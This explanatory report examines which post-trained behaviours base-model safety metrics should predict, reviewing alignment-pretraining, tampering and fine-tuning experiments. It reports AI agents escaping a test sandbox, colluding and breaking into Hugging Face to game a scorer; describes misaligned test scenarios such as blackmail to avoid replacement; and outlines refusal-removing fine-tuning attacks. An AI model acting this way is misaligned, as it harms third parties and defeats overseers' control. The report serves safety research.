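# Which post-trained behaviour should base-model safety metrics predict?

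## What is being predicted, and from what?

Base-model safety testing looks for harmful or misaligned tendencies in a large language model, a program that predicts text, before its developer turns it into an assistant. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude start as these text predictors, called base models, and only further training makes them answer questions and refuse some requests. Misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers or users or resisting being switched off, works against what they intend.

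An early test is appealing mainly because pretraining uses most of the compute, and a developer who finds a problem at that stage can still change the data or start from a different base model. Most users never interact with the base model, though, so a score on it is useful only if it predicts how the assistant behaves. A base-model test might also predict the assistant's behaviour in one setting but not in others. The same assistant can refuse dangerous requests in ordinary use, comply when somebody words the request cleverly, and behave differently again after a customer trains it further on their own data.

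### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then adapts the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.

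Many developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the other two, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the final fine-tuning, that mixes ordinary pretraining data with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instruction-style text. At this stage, developers adjust the quality of the data, the size of the training steps, and the length of text the model can take in, according to Mo, Shi and colleagues' survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025).

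In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion. Supervised fine-tuning then used 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes, which is under 1% of the tokens the base model had already processed. Preference tuning added 270,000 pairs.

The distinction between base models and assistants can be unclear. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their base models would learn the format of the later test. A score taken after midtraining may thus come from a model already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

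### Testing a model that only continues text

A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so it may respond to one with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, argue that evaluators should treat base models as "continuation models rather than incomplete chat models", which means writing each test as an unfinished text for the model to complete.

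One way to do this for safety is to supply the start of a harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote existing collections of harmful requests as openings for the model to complete. The score is the share of openings that the model completes harmfully. Researchers call this the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack, as here. An ordinarily pretrained model scored 44%, and a model pretrained on data filtered, rewritten and annotated for safety scored 11%.

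*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reused this test on models that differed in when the safety data entered pretraining. With ordinary random sampling, the base models that received the safety data partway through were safest, but with a search procedure that discards risky continuations, those that received it from the start were safest. The metric therefore depends on both the model and the method of generating text from it, so a validation study has to specify both.

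The other common test is multiple choice. In the version by Tice and colleagues, the prompt states "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", describes a situation, and offers two actions labelled A and B. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can build one that adopts the developers' goals or one that is secretly loyal to the present model's own goals. The score is the share of misaligned choices across 4,174 such questions. Small models often favour one letter regardless of which option it labels, so the researchers averaged over eight versions of each question (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

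This second test is meant to measure what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt asks it to act as a given persona. Because a base model can continue a villain's words as readily as a nurse's, it has no single alignment prior, and a score under "You are an AI" describes only that persona. A score near 50% is also hard to interpret, since random guessing would produce it too. On a separate personality test, a model trained on almost no text about AI scored close to chance, which the researchers attributed to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave.

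Neither test involves tasks with many steps, but Qin and colleagues show that a base model can at least attempt them. They gave base models real software bugs to fix, opened each task with the first three steps of a post-trained model's run, and let the base model continue. With one of their two software frameworks, six models solved between 7% and 38% of the bugs on a single attempt. This test measures skill, and a safety version would have to deal with the opening steps, because an assistant wrote them and the base model might continue in the assistant's well-behaved manner.

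### Complying with harm and choosing it

The two kinds of safety test measure different dispositions. The completion test measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, while the two-choice test measures how readily it chooses misaligned actions as an AI, such as deception or power-seeking, when no one has asked for harm.

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may be a poor proxy for whether it makes misaligned choices itself. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarising work by Betley and colleagues, reports that a model can keep refusing direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions become more misaligned. Post-training may also address refusal more than misalignment. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training safety data came largely from collections about misuse, such as dangerous capabilities and toxic content,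 whereas their questions concern deception and the pursuit of power. If a base model's completion score fails to predict misaligned choices in the assistant, the reason may be that the score was paired with the wrong behaviour, rather than that testing base models is a bad idea.

### Six behaviours to predict

A target outcome is the behaviour of the post-trained model that the base-model score should predict. Six candidates recur in the research.

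| Condition | What happens before the test | What evaluators score |
|---|---|---|
| Default chat | Nothing | Replies in ordinary conversation, including to plainly harmful requests |
| Default agentic behaviour | Nothing | Actions over a whole task, often with tools |
| Jailbreak | Someone designs an input to defeat the model's refusals | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Benign fine-tuning | Further training on harmless data, such as mathematics | Any safety behaviour, compared with before |
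| Harmful fine-tuning | Further training on harmful examples, to remove safety behaviour | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Further training on one kind of flawed data, such as bad medical advice | Answers to unrelated questions |

Default agentic behaviour has its own row because the sequence of actions in a long task can be harmful even when every message looks innocent. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used a second language model to rate complete runs on 72 tasks, once for safety and once for helpfulness.

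Benign fine-tuning is meant to improve a model at something like mathematics or customer service, so it does not count as an attack, but it can still undo safety training by accident. For this reason, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports safety scores both before and after it. Post-training may change little beyond the first few tokens of a reply (shallow safety alignment), which is one reason to expect the default and later conditions to differ.

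Harmful and narrow fine-tuning both use bad data. After harmful fine-tuning, evaluators look for roughly the behaviour that the data taught, but after narrow fine-tuning they look for misaligned behaviour in unrelated contexts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount the original finding, in which training on insecure computer code led a model to give misaligned answers to remarks like "I am bored". This spread of misalignment beyond the training task is called emergent misalignment.

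### X, Y and the order of models

Let X_i be the metric on base model i, and Y_i,c the behaviour of that model's post-trained version under condition c, one of the six rows above. The post-training has to be the same for every i, or the differences in Y will partly reflect differences in post-training. Validating the metric means choosing a c and measuring how well X predicts either the models' ranking on Y or the value of Y itself. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing among candidates, but a developer with a fixed limit on acceptable risk needs an estimate of the value.

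For ordering, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n models by X and again by Y, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute (when there are no ties)

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is +1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that you can infer little about one order from the other.

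Here is an invented example with four base models. All the figures are rates of harmful output, so higher is worse.

| Base model | X | Y, default chat | Y, jailbreak | Y, harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 22% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 15% | 65% |
| C | 30% | 4% | 41% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 5% | 38% | 35% |
| ρ with X | | +1.0 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

With n = 4, the denominator is 4 × 15 = 60. In default chat, every model keeps its rank, so Σd² = 0 and ρ = 1. Under the jailbreak, A and B swap places, and so do C and D. Each d is then 1 or −1, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. After harmful fine-tuning, the order reverses and the differences are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which gives Σd² = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1.

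A developer who picks A because of X has picked the best of the four models for ordinary chat, provided they keep control of it. If they publish its parameters for anyone to fine-tune, they have picked the one that ends up worst. We therefore can't say whether X works as a metric without specifying c.

In one set of real capability data, base-model scores ranked the post-trained models correctly but underestimated how well some would perform. Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light fine-tuning and found that their ranking on software tasks did not change (ρ = 1). They treat this as a consistency check and caution against reading it as proof that the base score fully predicts post-trained performance. The caution seems right, because four models have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance about one time in 24. Two of the models were also within 0.3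 percentage points of each other on the base test, and ρ would have been 0.8 if those two had swapped places. The weakest model rose from 7% to 19% after fine-tuning and the strongest from 34% to 37%, so the base scores, taken as estimates of post-trained scores, were much too low for the weaker models.

Yano and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the base model's scores. Models trained at a constant rate did worse as base models. At 8 billion parameters, they averaged 0.8 points below the best alternative on standard benchmarks, but after supervised fine-tuning they led by 1.1 points. The margins are small, but a developer who chose by the base score would have picked a model that did worse after fine-tuning.

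### Which model, or which question

Researchers also use "predict" in a second sense, and results of the two kinds are easy to confuse. Model-level prediction compares models, for example to predict whether A or D will turn out worse. Question-level prediction compares questions to predict which prompts a single model will fail on.

Zhang and colleagues scored pretrained models for harmlessness on each question, did the same for related models after narrow fine-tuning, and correlated the two lists of scores. The Pearson correlation averaged about 0.3 across their three question sets, so the pretrained scores account for about a tenth (0.3² = 0.09) of the variation between questions in the fine-tuned models' scores.

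A developer cannot use a question-level correlation to decide which base model to prefer. Suppose that model D fails every question 20 points more often than model A. D is the worse model, but adding 20 points to every score does not change the correlation. Conversely, X might rank ten models perfectly by their average failure rate without predicting which questions any of them will fail. Choosing among base models requires model-level evidence, which is more expensive to collect because someone has to pretrain and post-train a whole model for each data point.

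### What makes an outcome worth predicting

Three tests apply to each candidate outcome. The first is whether the outcome matters in practice, meaning that it represents something harmful that happens to real models.

The second is whether the outcome can be predicted from the base model at all. If the data in a later training stage almost entirely determine the behaviour, every base model will end up behaving in much the same way, and no base-model metric can help predict it.

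The third is whether evaluators can measure the outcome well enough to tell models apart. This already looks difficult for default chat. When Maini and colleagues gave their models safety training, the gap between 44% and 11% closed, and all of them complied with almost none of the harmful requests in standard tests. In the invented example, default rates of 1% and 2% on a test of 200 prompts would mean two harmful replies from one model and four from another. A second run could easily reverse the order of A and B, and the correlation in that column would no longer be perfect.

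## Which real situations does each outcome stand for?

How much an outcome matters depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Someone who can only message the model can jailbreak it but can't retrain it, while someone who has downloaded its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can do both. How the model is released also affects whether the developer can step in after something goes wrong.

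| Form of release | Outcomes that matter most | Who could cause harm | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat service | Default chat, jailbreak | Ordinary users by accident, or users who set out to defeat refusals | Watch for misuse, ban accounts, add safeguards |
| Fine-tuning service | Benign, harmful and narrow fine-tuning | Careless or malicious customers | Check the data, change the training, withdraw the result |
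| Downloadable weights | Any of the six | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Autonomous agents | Default agentic behaviour | Possibly nobody with bad intent | Stop the run, if someone notices in time |

The last row overlaps with the others, because an agent can run on a closed service or on downloaded weights.

On a closed service, every request passes through the developer's systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on a closed service may therefore stop working once the developer sees it.

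A fine-tuning service lets customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. Checking that data may not be enough, because a small dataset can cause emergent misalignment even when little in it looks suspicious, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They tested four changes a provider could make to the training itself. The best overall was mixing in general instruction examples chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

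Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, along with the risk that attackers could fine-tune them. The harm need not be deliberate. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact. A company's staff can also cause harm with a model that someone else modified before the company downloaded it.

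### The case for a post-attack target

Since nobody can take back released weights, the developer has to judge before release what other people could turn the model into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates are measured on the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

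A related argument applies to closed models too. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares testing models with structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the expected load. For language models, the paper proposes tampering with the weights, or with the internal activations while the model runs, as the extra load.

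To test the idea, they applied eight methods of unlearning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is training intended to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone do serious harm. They kept eight versions from each method and added one published model, making 65 in total. They then tried five attacks through the input and six through tampering, and recorded how much each attack raised the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test.

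The method that best balanced removing knowledge with preserving general ability cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. The best input attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly reliable cautious estimate of what an attacker could extract by prompting.

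Gentler forms of tampering were more useful for the separate problem of ranking models by their vulnerability to prompts. The success rates of pruning (removing some of the weights) and of fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text correlated with those of the input attacks, including the institute's. Che and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict each language model's worst result under input attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the predictors were all input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, which raised the variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

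These results support using tampering as a stress test, but they provide little evidence about base models. All 65 models come from the same Llama model and differ only in their unlearning, so any metric taken on the base model would have given them all the same score. The experiment also measured knowledge, whereas most base-model safety metrics measure a tendency to comply or to choose misaligned actions. Che and colleagues also ran an experiment on refusals, with nine models. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between the two, which they attributed to the small number of models.

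### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for misuse before its release. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

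The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The released model had scored zero on one biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill.

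Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The fine-tuned model scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

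This is a post-attack outcome, but it mostly measures capability. When refusals are close to zero, models differ mainly in what they know and can do, and there is no obvious reason why a base-model score for harmful completions or misaligned choices would predict those differences. A test of the base model's knowledge seems more likely to predict them, although even the amount of relevant pretraining data can be a poor predictor. OpenAI gave gpt-oss about half as much biology-related pretraining data as its closed o4-mini model. After the same anti-refusal training, the two performed similarly on biology tests.

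The worst case in such a test also depends on the attacker the evaluators assume. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI told METR that it had set its biological risk thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came.

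*TamperBench* (2026) extends this approach by putting benign and adversarial fine-tuning into one test framework and scoring both the usefulness and the harmfulness of a model after fine-tuning. The usefulness score is necessary because a model that is bad at everything can look resistant to tampering. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the unlearning method that best resisted tampering produced models that struggled to write fluently.

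*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, also starts from the fact that releasing weights is irreversible. The company wants to combine safety testing with staged releases, choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each stage. Staging would let a developer learn from real use before releasing the weights, and so rely less on prediction.

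### Objections to a post-attack target

Most people who use a model never attack it, including many who download the weights. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI safety company Gray Swan, argues in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model is reasonably aligned by default. The company could not learn this from a metric that predicted only behaviour after tampering.

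The case for a post-attack target is strong when the tampered model would be very capable, because one person with a sufficiently dangerous model might cause more harm than a million well-meaning users. The case is weaker for a model like gpt-oss, if OpenAI was right that even determined fine-tuning left it below the High level. Everyday failures could make up more of the total harm from such a model.

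Another objection is that users of a closed model can't tamper with its weights unless the provider sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. Che and colleagues' results suggest that tampering can still help a developer find weaknesses that a future jailbreak might exploit. However, tampering recovered far more from their best unlearned model than any of their input attacks did, so it overstates the risk from prompting. For a closed service with no fine-tuning, resistance to jailbreaks is the more direct outcome to predict, and tampering works better as a supplementary check.

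The hardest objection is that an attack may measure what the attacker taught the model. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to find errors in biology protocols, any improvement partly reflected their training data. A base-model metric can't predict what someone else will later put in a dataset.

A small attack can uncover knowledge the model already has without teaching it much. Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 examples raised biology accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step can hardly teach that much biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the model.

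This reasoning applies less well to behaviour. A few examples may well be enough to teach a model to comply, whatever its tendencies as a base model, and its compliance would then tell us little about those tendencies. Using the same attack on every model helps, because any remaining differences must come partly from the models. However, a strong enough attack may leave no differences to measure.

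### Serious harm without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

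The agents seem to have attacked mainly to get information about the test's automatic scorer, so they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. In their recorded reasoning, they identified the attack as outside the scope of their work, but they went ahead anyway.

Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. No outsider had jailbroken either model or fine-tuned it for misuse. METR believes that neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with every request.

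Still, it would be misleading to treat the incident as typical of what customers encounter. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was a prototype that the company never intended to release, and the test ran without the safeguards used in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is best understood as default agentic behaviour under unusually difficult conditions. However, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

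A default outcome limited to chat would have missed this behaviour, which developed over long runs and in response to obstacles. OpenAI found that 22% of the test's tasks were ones no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. It also found that agents could become more likely to take part as they used more reasoning. Measuring this outcome therefore requires long tasks, some of which should be impossible to complete honestly.

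OpenAI had full control of the weights throughout, but that helped only once its staff understood what was happening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged earlier activity from the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, when it stopped the tests.

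Agentic tests may also separate models better than tests of harmful chat requests, where safety-trained models can all score close to zero. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's public tracker measures how often agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those models also had different post-training, so the spread doesn't show that a base-model metric could predict the outcome.

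OpenAI's account gives some reason to doubt that a base-model metric could predict cheating or probing of systems outside the task. Both became more common over the reinforcement learning runs that contributed to the main model, and the training sometimes rewarded them. However, OpenAI did not compare different base models under the same reinforcement learning, so the base model may still affect how readily such habits form. The company plans to add more data on safe agent behaviour to pretraining, and its midtraining experiment offers some evidence on whether the effects of such early data can survive later training.

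## Do base-model measurements predict how the model behaves by default?

So far, base-model scores have predicted large differences in default behaviour fairly well when the test given after post-training closely resembles the one given to the base model. They have been much worse at ranking similar models, and there is little evidence that they predict behaviour in open conversation or on long tasks. In some experiments, the model with the worse base score became the better-behaved assistant.

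Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the data a base model learns from, give every version the same post-training, and compare the results.

### The same questions before and after post-training

A lot of writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues asked whether a model trained on such text learns to predict this behaviour from an AI, and then behaves that way itself when a prompt describes it as an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

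They trained four base models that differed only in their AI-related data. They trained the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, they used a list of keywords to remove text about AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, then replaced the removed text, about 9% of the pretraining data, with more of what remained. The other two models received the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or about 1% of the training data. These documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, show an AI facing a difficult choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

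The 4,174 test questions fall into two sets. The 2,671 article questions draw on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents describe similar scenarios. The other 1,503 draw on a textbook. The researchers generated no documents to match these, so they help show whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios the models had read about.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained figures come from tests with a standing instruction that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

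| Model | Articles, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, base | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment added | 50.8% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Alignment added | 9.2% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

The alignment-added model made the fewest misaligned choices at both stages, including on the textbook questions. The filtered model also kept some of its advantage over the unfiltered one. But the misalignment-added model went from worst to second best.

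On the article questions, the rank differences for the alignment-added, filtered, unfiltered and misalignment-added models are 0, −1, −1 and 2, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The post-trained order was the same under every instruction the researchers tried and on both sets of questions. A correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence with four models, since nine of the 24 possible orders would give one at least that high. On the textbook questions, the correlation also depends on a near-tie between the unfiltered and misalignment-added base models, and would have been 0.8 if those two had swapped places.

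Tice and colleagues also trained seven variants. Some combined filtering with the aligned documents, and others received their synthetic documents only in midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation on the article questions rises to about 0.79.

Most of that correlation comes from the gap between two groups. The six models with aligned documents scored between 1% and 9% as base models and between 7% and 14% after post-training. The other five went from between 31% and 74% to between 21% and 43%. Within the aligned group the correlation is about −0.14, so the base score didn't help in choosing among those six. The base model with the lowest score made misaligned choices 0.9% of the time. After post-training it reached 9.4%, nearly the same as the alignment-added model in the table, which had scored 9.2% as a base model.

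The base scores were also poor estimates of the final values. Post-training reduced misaligned choices in all five models trained without aligned documents and increased them, sometimes very slightly, in all six trained with aligned documents. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to their safety data's focus on misuse. A developer who needed a misaligned-choice rate below 5% would have approved four of the eleven base models, but none of those four met the limit after post-training.

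Personality tests on the same models predicted even less. Before post-training, the models trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered and misalignment-added models. Post-training removed most of these differences. The unfiltered and misalignment-added models still had somewhat raised psychopathy scores, but the researchers considered this result inconclusive. The base models hardly differed on more ordinary traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

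There is some reason to trust the misalignment questions, because a capable model can tell which answer is misaligned. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. This doesn't show that a model that picks the aligned option would also behave well in a real situation.

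A bigger weakness is that the researchers trained each model only once, because each cost about $35,000 to train. Their error bars cover variation in the wording of the questions but not variation between training runs. The 13-point gap between the unfiltered and misalignment-added models is large compared with those error bars, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if both models were trained again.

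The experiment also tested the base and post-trained models on the same questions. It therefore shows that a model's answers partly persist through post-training, but not that they predict its ordinary behaviour. The differences survived further training on harmless data too, but they did not protect against emergent misalignment.

### From multiple choice to conversations and tasks

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues measured a wider range of outcomes. They made three versions of a pretrained model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. They did not train the third on either set.

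All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or distorted the effect of the documents. In the tests, the model could reason at length before each answer or action.

On the multiple-choice questions, the version trained on aligned documents did best, followed by the one with no extra documents and then the one trained on misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so this order would occur by chance one time in six.

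The models did not rank in a consistent order across the seven chat tests. These included tests of compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, deception in conversations selected from real ChatGPT use, and whether the model would blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a set of dilemmas about human well-being.

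Both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well on all seven tests as the version without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment in any form may have made the subject more prominent to the model. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests, which the experiment didn't control for.

The agentic tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and situations in which it could secretly break rules. The version trained on aligned documents did best on tests of falsified logs and of collusion between agents, and worst on a test that involved checking a long document. The three versions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the agentic tests.

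The two experiments overlap in one condition. Tice and colleagues trained some variants on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents during midtraining only, which is close to OpenAI's quantity. After post-training, the variants trained on aligned documents made misaligned choices on 14% of the article questions, those trained on misaligned documents did so on 42%, and the unfiltered model did so on 34%. OpenAI's three versions ranked in the same order on these questions, so for this type of question the finding extends to a more capable model and a different kind of post-training.

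Outside this overlap, neither experiment can confirm or refute the other. Tice and colleagues did not test open-ended conversation on their main models, which, at 6.9 billion parameters, lacked the skills for tasks that require tools. The OpenAI models had no safety training, so their behaviour is not quite a finished product's default. Safety training might erase or strengthen the documents' remaining effect.

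The three models showed no consistent order in OpenAI's chat and agentic tests. The reinforcement learning may have overwritten the effect of the documents, 340 million tokens may have been too few, or the effect may not extend to situations unlike those in the documents. The last explanation seems the most likely, because the models still differed on multiple-choice questions after the same reinforcement learning. If that training had completely erased the effect, those differences should have disappeared too.

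This is a problem for base-model metrics in general, since multiple choice is one of the few formats a base model can handle. A metric could accurately predict the assistant's answers to more multiple-choice questions and still not predict how it behaves with users. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could check this by testing them in ordinary conversation.

Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind that study, now focuses its research mainly on the persistence of alignment priors through reinforcement learning. It argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment.

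### When the worse base model turns out better

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found a reversal like that of the misalignment-added model, but with toxic language. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the training data, and they trained two models at each level.

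Each model continued 3,000 prompts from the Toxigen dataset, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The base model trained on clean data scored 41.4, and the one trained with 10% toxic data scored 49.5. Preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning both reversed this order, so a developer who chose the base model with the lower score would have ended up with the more toxic assistant. After preference tuning, the clean-data model scored 38.9 and the other scored 27.5. The gap was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6.

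Base toxicity rose at each of five levels of toxic data, from 0% to 20%. After preference tuning, the toxicity scores at those levels were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3, which have a rank correlation of −0.7 with the base scores. Adding more toxic data did not always lower the tuned score, which was slightly higher at 20% than at the two levels before it. The best proportion would probably be different for a larger model.

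The explanation that Li and colleagues propose concerns how models represent concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activations, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

which is its overlap with the most similar other concept. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all the others. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had a high entanglement, which fell as they added more examples of it.

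By the same reasoning, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity poorly, so training against toxicity would also disturb other concepts. More toxic examples would give later training a clearer target. The evidence in the language models is consistent with this but fairly weak. Simple classifiers reading the internal activations recognised toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average.

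Tice and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened to their misalignment-added model. Training on many examples of misaligned AIs might have made it easier to train away from that behaviour. Their variants complicate this explanation, though, because the models given these examples only in midtraining or just after it ended up worse than the unfiltered one, at about 42% and 43% misaligned choices.

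The bad examples may therefore help later only if they appear throughout pretraining. That would fit the toxicity experiment, where they were present throughout. Quantity might also explain the result, because the late variants were trained on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training began, the misalignment-added model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

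In both experiments, the base score measured how often the model produced the bad behaviour but not how easily later training could change it. Default behaviour depends on both. If bad data makes the behaviour more frequent but also easier to remove, a metric based only on frequency will sometimes rank models in the wrong order. A better metric might also measure how much the score changes after a small, standard amount of post-training.

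The reversals don't justify preferring bad base scores in general. The alignment-added models had the best scores on the misalignment questions at both stages, and writing a toxic continuation is a different behaviour from making a misaligned choice.

### Differences that appear only in preference tuning

Researchers running validation studies also have to decide how much post-training a model needs before they measure the outcome. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that stopping after supervised fine-tuning can hide an effect of pretraining.

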